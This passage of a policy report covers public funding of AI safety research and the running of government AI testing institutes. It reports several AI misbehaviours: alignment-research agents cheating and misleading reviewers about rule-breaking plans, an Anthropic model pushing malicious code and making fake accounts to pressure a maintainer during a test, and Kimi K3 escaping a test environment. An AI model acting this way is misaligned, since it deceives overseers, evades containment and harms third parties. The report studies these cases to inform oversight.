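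An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. This count includes all company patents in areas close to the funded research, even those that did not cite it, so it already accounts for projects that companies dropped because the government was doing the same work. Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so a funder that judges each grant only by its stated aim may miss much of its benefit.

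However, a patent is a poor measure of what society gains. *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?* (Ouellette, 2018) points out that the true return could be much higher, if companies use research they don't cite, or lower, if they cite papers that didn't really influence them. The result also depends on what counts as a link. A later study, described in Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, looked for links between drugs approved this century and the lowest-scoring 40% of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007. The patents on 14 drugs directly acknowledged support from those grants, while more than half of the drugs had patents citing at least one paper the grants had paid for. The first count probably misses some drugs that depended on the research, and the second surely includes some that didn't.

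Estimated returns for the whole economy are larger but take longer to appear. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined all the major postwar changes in research budgets at five American federal agencies. They estimate that nondefence research returned 140% to 210% through higher business productivity, with gains becoming clear only after 8 to 15 years. Nondefence funding also increased the number of people who earned science doctorates and worked in research. They found little evidence of a lasting gain from defence research, possibly because so much of it is secret.

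These results make it hard to argue that public research money simply replaces private money. They are much less useful for estimating how many precautions a pound of AI safety funding will buy. A drug company patents a discovery because it expects to profit from it, so it needs no further encouragement to use research that helps. An AI developer may agree with a safety finding and still decline to spend three months acting on it. A lag of 8 to 15 years would also be far too long for someone who needs an answer before the next generation of models, although a new test for a known failure can be useful within weeks.

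Economists still disagree about the basics, even in medicine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* on the returns to federal science says that researchers in the field can't tell what research investment produces, for whom, how quickly, and compared with what alternative.

### Ways of paying

Small grants suit a field where nobody knows what will work. AISI's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so it can fund many ideas and lose little on each one that fails. A grant of that size might pay one or two researchers for a year. It won't pay for training a large model, and the paperwork is heavy relative to the money.

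A large directed programme puts most of the money behind one idea. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. The programme seeks mathematically rigorous assurances about how an AI system will behave. Such a programme can build shared tools that no single grant holder would attempt. But if the central idea fails, most of the £59 million may be lost, and the full sum would pay for about 130 grants of £450,000.

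With a prize, the funder doesn't have to pick the winner beforehand and pays only for success. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year AI Cyber Challenge, with the final in August 2025. Organisers planted flaws in widely used software, and the finalists' AI systems found 54 of them and fixed 43. The winning team received $4 million. This worked because organisers could clearly judge whether a planted flaw had been found. Nobody can yet write an equally clear rule for "this model will not deceive its operators", and contestants would work to beat whatever substitute test the organisers used. Prizes also favour teams with enough money to cover their own costs if they lose.

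Computing credits let academics run experiments that a university budget couldn't cover. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million of them to the Alignment Project, AISI's largest grant scheme. Credits probably cost a cloud company less than their face value, which makes them easy to donate, but a researcher can't use them to hire an assistant. A credit for one company's cloud or models also ties the research to that company.

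Guidance writers are best served by funding for a specified end product, such as a validated test for a particular ability by a particular date. The Alignment Project partly follows this model. It pays monthly in arrears against milestones, requires a final report, and accepts papers, code or prototypes as proof that the work is done, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Paying in arrears protects the taxpayer but is hard on a small charity that has to pay salaries first. Milestones can also penalise a researcher who learns in the third month that the plan was wrong, which is often a project's most useful finding.

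For-profit applicants to the Alignment Project may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a stake in the company. Investors will look for safety products that sell, which are also the ones most likely to attract private money without government help.

### The UK Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The UK government's listing, *The Alignment Project*, lists two priority questions: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it is trying to, and how to design systems that don't try. Researchers anywhere could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and the funders said they might consider more.

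AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants on 20 February 2026, by which time new donors had raised the total funding to £27 million. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The success rate was therefore at most 7.5%, and £27 million divided by 60 gives a mean grant of about £450,000. The mean is less certain because the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page says the first round awarded over £27 million, whereas the February press release said the money would be "made available". It is also unclear whether the total includes the AWS credits. If it includes £5 million of them, the mean cash grant falls to about £367,000.

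A low success rate wastes applicants' time. If each of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications took one person a week, together they took about 14 person-years. AISI limited the waste by first asking for a short expression of interest, so only the 101 shortlisted teams had to write a full proposal.

AISI required every proposal to pass on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. None of these criteria explicitly covers whether the research would happen without AISI's funding or whether it might advance AI capabilities, though applicants had to explain why they needed the money. AISI staff called research sponsors reviewed the expressions of interest. Each shortlisted team then worked with a sponsor for several weeks to improve its plan and budget. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. Sponsors did not sit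 on the panel because AISI worried that they would argue for the teams they had helped.

That separation is good practice, but it came late in the process. About 700 of the 740 rejections happened at the first stage, before the independent panel saw any applications. Shortlisted teams had a 59% chance of a grant, so the most important decision was the shortlisting, which the institute's own staff did based on a short form.

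Companies that build or sell AI are among the funders. Anthropic and AWS joined at the launch, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The advisory board includes Sydney Levine, a Google DeepMind researcher, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also sits on OpenAI's board. City AM said that relying so heavily on corporate partners raised questions about independence. A fund might avoid research its donors would dislike, such as a study showing that their safety tests don't work.

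OpenAI replies that its money only let AISI fund more of the projects it had already vetted, and neither created a selection process nor influenced the existing one. The timing supports this, since OpenAI announced its grant after experts had reviewed the proposals. At the mean grant size, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. But the reply covers only one donor in one funding round. AISI told applicants in its rules that some funders, which it did not name, might apply their own additional scoring. It also left limits on publication to be decided case by case, depending on the funder. A researcher who hopes for a second grant, or for access to a company's models, may also avoid an awkward question without being asked to. AISI could answer much of the criticism by publishing which funder paid for each project, which funders did their own scoring, and what limits they put on publication.

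Continuity has been a bigger problem than independence so far. In February 2026, both AISI and the government said a second round would open that summer. AISI now says on the project's page that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. A mathematician who was thinking of moving into alignment because of the first round has reason to hesitate. The grants are also short: AISI recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly, and ruled out paying for a full four-year doctorate. If public research money is useful mainly because it trains people, as the American evidence partly suggests, a single round of short grants is a weak way to achieve that.

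It is too early to judge the results, because a project that began in March 2026 and lasted 6 to 24 months would end between September 2026 and March 2028. Besides the Stanford work on optimisers, AISI gives two other examples of what it funded. One is an AI system from LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The other is a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on the incentives around deployed AI systems. None of the three is likely to produce practical guidance soon. That is reasonable for a fund meant to support research that companies neglect, as long as another programme pays for work on the practical questions.

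AISI could also learn from the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down, many of them presumably close in quality to the weakest ones it funded. If it asked those teams in 2027 what they did next, it could make a rough version of the comparison that Azoulay and colleagues made at the NIH. The result would be imprecise with so few projects, but it would be better evidence of additionality than what applicants write on their forms.

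### Other public programmes and company budgets

Several governments pay outside researchers to work on AI risk. The sizes below are the totals that funders announced, and some include private money.

| Programme | Announced size | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | Over £27 million | Ways to keep AI systems to their intended purpose |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA, UK) | £59 million | Mathematical assurances about AI behaviour |
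| Systemic Safety Grants (AISI, UK) | £8.5 million | Protecting hospitals, finance and power grids from AI failures |
| Challenge Fund (AISI, UK) | £5 million | Open questions about misuse, safeguards and security |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | The institute's work, including a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US National Science Foundation) | $20 million | University research on AI systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions |
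| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | S$50 million | Research on trustworthy technology, in a centre that later became the country's AI safety institute |

The Systemic Safety Grants, AISI's first scheme, support 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures, which is close to the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for. The US National Science Foundation set up its programme in 2023 with the charity Open Philanthropy, so it also mixes public and private money. DARPA's cyber challenge differs from the other programmes in the table because it used AI to repair ordinary software, but it has the clearest result of any of them, in flaws found and fixed. AISI's announcements count applications, institutions, countries and projects, which measure interest in the funding rather than what it achieved.

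These are large sums by the standards of philanthropy. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest charitable funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about three times that, or $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used.

These sums are small next to the companies' budgets. The same $36 million is less than half of the $78 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4, a model released in 2023. OpenAI says it invests heavily in its own alignment research but does not say how much. Any such figure would be hard to interpret, because a company can reasonably count the same work as both safety research and product improvement. A government cannot match the developers' spending, so it has to choose questions that they are not studying.

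### Salaries or computing time

AI agents can now do some alignment research themselves, which may change what a grant should pay for. Researchers usually need money for salaries more than anything else. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. In their experiment, nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each proposed ideas, ran tests and shared findings with the others.

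Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents worked on how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People may face a similar problem if they one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it reached its full potential. Two human researchers got to 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics, but only 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried it on a commercial model with its normal training systems, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

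The larger test, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

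The agents reduced all ten failures, including on a test they had not been working towards, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. In a further trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it brought the model's safety audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

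The comparison with humans favored the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to produce an idea and no chance to revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human proposals closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as a case for letting agents find promising methods that people then refine, rather than as a direct contest.

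*TasteVal* (2026) made a fairer comparison, though it tested a different skill, which was how well people and models choose experiments and interpret the results. Its 24 experts, recently at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, spent 4 to 16 hours on paid background reading. They then worked with the same coding agent and the same computing and time limits as the models. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best human attempt. A funder that wants to know whether agents can replace the people on a grant should look for a comparison like this.

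Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's use of the model and $150 an hour for each human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, although the chips cost extra. The April figure of $22 an hour, which includes training, is safer for planning. The average Alignment Project grant of £450,000, or about $600,000, would pay for 4,000 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, roughly two years of one person's work, or 27,000 hours of an agent's time at $22 an hour.

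The agents' success doesn't justify spending a public funder's whole grant on them. They did well on failures that already have good tests, because they could try something, see a score and improve. When they worked towards only one test, their methods did not carry over to others. A new or rare failure may have no test at all, and failures that appear only after days of independent work are expensive to measure even once. The well-measured failures also tend to be those that annoy customers, and Anthropic has already paid for research on them and released the code. More research on these failures is therefore a poor use of public money by the test of additionality.

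In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), three AISI researchers and the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, make a more basic objection. They distinguish tasks with a checkable answer from tasks on which human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding whether a set of test results shows that a model is safe. If people train agents by rewarding research that looks right, the mistakes that survive will be those that reviewers are worst at spotting. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistake, so that 20 studies agree without providing 20 independent pieces of evidence. In most sciences a later experiment would expose the error, but here developers might release a dangerous model first. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role in late-stage automation to that of a funding body judging the output of a grant, which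 is not reassuring, because funding bodies often read little of what they fund.

Chen and colleagues found some evidence of the problem on easier tasks, where agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and the researchers warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

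Much of the staff time should therefore go to checking. If a researcher needs two hours to examine one method properly, examining only the ten best of 150 would take 20 hours and cost $3,000 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid, three times the agents' model fees. Somebody also has to build the tests, keep some of them hidden, and notice failures that nobody has measured yet. Anthropic similarly suggested after its April experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

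A grant written in late 2026 should probably include much more money for computing than one written in mid-2025, with the salaries going to people who design tests and check results. The Alignment Project already lets researchers charge for computing, but it pays in arrears, so a small team would struggle to cover a large bill. Computing credits solve that problem, but a company whose models the team is studying could withdraw its credits after an unwelcome finding. A government could buy computing time and pass it on to researchers, under a contract that stops the supplier from cutting them off because of their results.

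## Running a government institute that tests AI models

Grants pay outside researchers to study AI risk, but they mostly study models that are already public. Officials writing advice about next year's models need to see them before release. The British and American institutes therefore ask developers for early access and test the models themselves.

A government also has information about attackers that it can't share with companies. If a developer hires biologists to check whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, they can judge whether the model's answers are correct. But an intelligence agency may know which step real groups have failed at, and help with that step matters far more than help with the others. Testers with security clearance can focus on that step without telling the developer why.

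Government testers are also independent of the developer. A company that tests its own product wants to release it, and a private testing firm may depend on developers for its income. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, partly because they don't take money from the developers they would assess. But governments also have commercial interests. NIST calls CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, so the same office looks for faults in companies' products and helps those companies deal with the government.

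### Staff and money

Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and few governments can match their pay. The UK AI Security Institute calls itself a "startup in government" and has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It offers them computing resources and early access to top models, which universities usually can't offer. CAISI has attracted strong researchers too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models.

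CAISI has much less to spend. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If an experienced researcher costs $400,000 a year with overheads, the full amount would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing.

Two published comparisons imply that the UK institute's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million, though they use different figures for CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISSI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times CAISSI's funding, but it counts about $15 million for CAISSI this year, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The UK institute also has more than three times the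 staff, so it may have up to twice as much money per employee, though some of that money goes to outside researchers as grants.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, within the Commerce Department |
| Annual funding | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Powers over developers | None | None |
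| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Head in autumn 2026 | Henry de Zoete | NIST's director, in an acting role |

### Computing power and safe test conditions

Tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power because a model has to attempt long tasks many times. In a hypothetical example with modest numbers, attempting 200 tasks ten times each at $20 an attempt would cost $40,000 for one model and one type of risk. Testing 40 models this way would cost $1.6 million, about a sixth of CAISSI's appropriation, unless developers waived their fees.

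An institute also needs a safe place to run its tests. Evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and a realistic hacking test may give the model an internet connection. In July 2026, during a test by the UK institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted, but it was lucky that the project had a maintainer who could refuse the code.

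Other testers have had similar trouble. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet while a third party was measuring its performance, according to a letter to the commerce secretary from Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China.

The obvious precautions are to keep test systems off the internet, build copies of real websites for the model to attack, and have someone watching who can stop the run. An institute also needs a plan for warning outsiders whose systems a model has reached. But a sealed environment is less realistic, and models increasingly recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues found. A perfectly safe test may therefore give a poor idea of how the model behaves in use. An institute can reasonably accept some loss of realism for most tests, and allow internet access only when testers can't answer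 their question without it.

### How testing agreements work

A government institute without legal powers gets access to AI models through agreements with their developers. CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

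Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that under the agreements, a developer gives government evaluators a model before release, often a version with weaker safeguards or none. Testing such a version shows what a criminal could do after defeating the safeguards, which a test of the finished product might miss. Specialists from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can take place in classified facilities. The evaluators can test the model again after its public release.

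CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The evaluations focused on abilities that matter for national security. CAISSI's mandate lists cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as the main examples. The total is a poor measure of how thorough the tests were, since a two-day check and a two-month study each count as one evaluation.

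For example, on 8 July 2026 CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's general abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched a four-month-old Anthropic model. GLM-5.2 would help an AI agent develop cyberattacks, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. But it seemed harder than other Chinese open-weight models to trick into ignoring its safeguards or obeying an attacker's hidden instructions.

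These results can help a company choose a model, but they came too late to affect the release. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also get around its safeguards. Early access matters most for these models, because a developer can't take back a file that thousands of people have copied.

Testing can also lead a developer to fix its product. In September 2025 OpenAI said the American institute had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have controlled that computer and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse after the UK institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

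More recent findings have come mostly from Britain. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. The difference may reflect the institutes' staffing and budgets, or CAISI's findings may have been secret, so the documents are only weak evidence that CAISI found nothing.

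### When a company declines a test or ignores a finding

Companies can legally refuse to sign a testing agreement. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly called on Meta in June to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. Such pressure works only on companies that care what the government thinks of them. Meta does because it has much other business with Washington, but a small foreign developer might not.

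A company can also sign a testing agreement and then disregard what the testers find. Neither frontier developers nor other federal agencies are legally required to act on CAISI's results. A developer may still fix a flaw to avoid embarrassment or protect its customers, but it has less reason to do so if the flaw mainly endangers other people and the institute doesn't publish the finding.

The UK institute depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and a foreign government for access to models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, described a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from the institute until the US government had examined them. The stated reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model,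 and said it was working with the US government to widen access. The UK institute had the larger budget and probably the better record of finding flaws, but it still could not test the model without access.

A government may also have binding powers separate from its testing agreements. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence for the public distribution of Anthropic's most capable new models. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Representative Liccardo, described this as what appeared to be a significant new use of that law. CAISI seems to have tested the models days before Anthropic took them offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president argued over what to do, and the Commerce Department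 later worked with Anthropic to make the models available again.

The power to block a model makes it riskier for companies to ignore a test's findings, but it may also make them reluctant to submit models, because the results could be used to justify a block. Governments could reduce that reluctance by saying in advance which findings would lead to restrictions. Companies would then know what they were risking, and officials would find it harder to restrict a model because of a rumour or a lobbyist's advice.

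### Publishing the results

An institute has to set its rules for publication before it gets an awkward result. Other researchers need the methods and findings to check the work, and people who write guidance need them to know which precautions failed. But an attacker could also use a full report to defeat a safeguard. Security researchers have long dealt with this by telling the company privately, allowing time for a repair and then publishing. That practice suits a flaw in a chatbot's defences, but not the finding that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, since there may be no repair that would make the details safe to publish.

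In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISSI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, described the halt as a pause while the administration implemented its 2 June executive order. The officials had grown concerned that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISSI was to continue testing and share its results inside the government.

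The halt was partial. CAISSI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July and, later that month, a joint evaluation with the UK institute of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The joint evaluation found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. According to Khanna, though, CAISSI had stopped reporting whether Chinese models repeat propaganda and censor answers, even though the administration's AI plan directed it to study the subject. CAISSI has also continued to work on guidance, including the November draft on measuring what a model adds to people's abilities, but the public now sees much less of the testing behind that guidance.

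Objections came from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) should assess the dangers of advanced models, but argued that open findings help every American researcher who builds tests. He also pointed out that CAISI had used its reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to warn businesses about security flaws in the company's models.

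The executive order moved part of the testing into a classified process that measures models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Participating developers give the government access to the highest-scoring models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The NSA's director helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process can catch an error if the same official sets and applies the standard. It proposes that outside research centres with security clearance check the assessments, while federal agencies keep the final decision. This would add time and cost, but it would allow independent review without publishing anything dangerous.

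It is easier to justify keeping the details of an attack secret than the rules of a testing scheme. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Protection from political direction

CAISI has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in charge. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quoted no criticism of Fall's work, and a department official said the appointment had always been an interim one. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. Officials expected to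 name a permanent successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

Burns's removal makes recruitment harder as well. An institute that needs people who have built frontier models will have to hire from a few companies, and any of those companies may fall out with the government. Researchers who might lose a government job because of a former employer have a good reason to stay in the private sector.

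Control was also moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios to help manage the institute. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

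Critics told the news agency they worried that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that working closely with the White House could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISSI's record supports the second argument, because it had little influence while its officials still reported to the Commerce Department. It played only a small part in the June decisions about Anthropic's models and in the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though it was set up to inform such decisions.

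Britain's experience gives the argument some support. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. In Transformer's view, the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. Its findings still appeared in companies' published documents in 2026.

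The UK institute isn't independent of ministers. It belongs to a government department, and the technology secretary renamed it in 2025 to reflect a focus on security risks, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). A minister could presumably tell it to study something else.

An institute's contact with politicians is therefore less worrying if it publishes its methods and most of its results, because outsiders can then see when a conclusion doesn't follow from the tests. If it publishes nothing, they can't tell whether an official softened a finding. The White House removed one CAISSI director, then restricted publication in June, and later sought closer control of the institute's officials at a time when outsiders could check fewer of their findings. That makes the critics' concern harder to dismiss. The promised benefits had also not arrived by November, when CAISSI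 still had an annual allocation of $10 million.

A government could protect its testers at little expense by appointing the director for a fixed term and requiring a written reason for dismissal. It could also require the institute to publish each assessment within, say, 90 days, except for any passage that the director certified would help an attacker. Ministers would keep their right to ignore the results but would find it harder to hide them.

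### The House bill

No law specifically sets out CAISI's duties, so an administration can change them or close the institute without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would write the institute into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026.

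The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 appropriation but about a quarter of the British budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. A House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million, according to Transformer. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many top technical experts the institute could hire.

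The bill calls for a study of whether the institute should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with national security, or to the State or War Department. They worry that the Commerce Department exists to promote business, which a safety finding may hurt. Moving the institute might solve that problem, but the Energy Department has its own programmes to promote and the War Department buys AI systems.

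Legal status would give CAISSI's staff more security and make the institute harder to abolish. It would not require developers to submit models or act on the institute's findings, or require the president to consider them. The committee vote is the bill's last reported step. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

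## Writing best-practice guidance from research findings

To turn test results into advice for developers, someone has to judge which findings about one model will hold for others. At NIST, officials gather evidence, draft a document, ask the public for comments, revise the draft, publish a final version and keep it up to date. NIST's guidelines on the misuse of AI models, AI 800-1, had reached a second draft by January 2025, but NIST has never published a final version.

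### From evidence to a first draft

Guidance writers can draw on published studies, their own tests and the experience of practitioners. For AI 800-4, a 2026 report on monitoring models after release, NIST combined practitioner workshops with a systematic literature review. Workshops can reveal practices that companies have never written down, though people representing an employer have a reason to leave out its failures. Writing up the findings also takes time, and NIST needed more than five months to publish those from its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. One finding was that roles need to be clarified when an incident involves a model's developer, the company that deployed it and its users, but NIST left that for future work.

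AI 800-1 began with President Biden's 2023 executive order, which told the Commerce Department to write guidelines for developers of powerful models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in 2024. It covers deliberate misuse of general-purpose models, for example to build a biological weapon, break into computers or make sexual images of children. Its seven objectives for developers are to anticipate misuse, plan for it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, release the model only once the risk is under control, watch for misuse afterwards, and be open about the whole process.

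Each objective comes with practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and a list of documents that would show whether the developer had done so. Suppose a developer worries about a criminal group that wants help with a pathogen. Before training the model, the developer writes a threat profile that names the attacker, the task and the abilities that would help. It also uses similar models to estimate how much the new one might help. After training, it tests the model for those abilities and hires a red team, people who play the attacker, to try to get past the safeguards. If they succeed, the developer can add safeguards, limit the release or delay it. After release, it looks for signs that real criminals are trying the same thing.

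The institute acknowledged that much of this advice went beyond settled science. It warned that developers lacked effective ways to judge whether safeguards would work in real conditions, and that a model's score on one task might be a poor predictor of its performance on a similar one.

### What changed between the drafts

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025, after more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes. The institute added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, and a third on measuring misuse risk. It also added advice for other businesses, such as cloud providers and app stores, and made the guidelines easier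 to apply to open models. The second draft puts more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools.

NIST's list leaves out several places where the advice became weaker.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to the model's expected abilities, considering the organisation's risk tolerance |
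| Security planning | Define security goals and a timeline for reaching them | Plan the necessary security practices "when appropriate" |
| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Treat independence as one factor among several |
| Release when risk is not under control | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
| Theft by insiders | Limit access to the weights | Limit access, or require two people to act together |

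Commenters with different aims said they had influenced the text. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from an advocacy group that wanted stronger safety measures, also welcomed changes in line with its earlier feedback. It's unclear from these statements who asked for the weaker wording. NIST may have had an innocent reason for some of it. Nobody can yet calculate the probability that a model will lead to a biological attack, so a numerical threshold might have implied false precision. But a developer can cancel a release without such a calculation, so the weaker wording on cancelling releases is harder to explain.

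Five days after the second draft appeared, President Trump revoked the order that had called for it. The comment period closed on 15 March 2025. In early December 2026, almost 21 months later, NIST still listed the second draft among its institute's updates, with no final version. Developers can still use the draft, and much of it is sensible, but a buyer or a court has less reason to rely on a document that its publisher hasn't finished.

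### NIST's framework and the new guidance on agents

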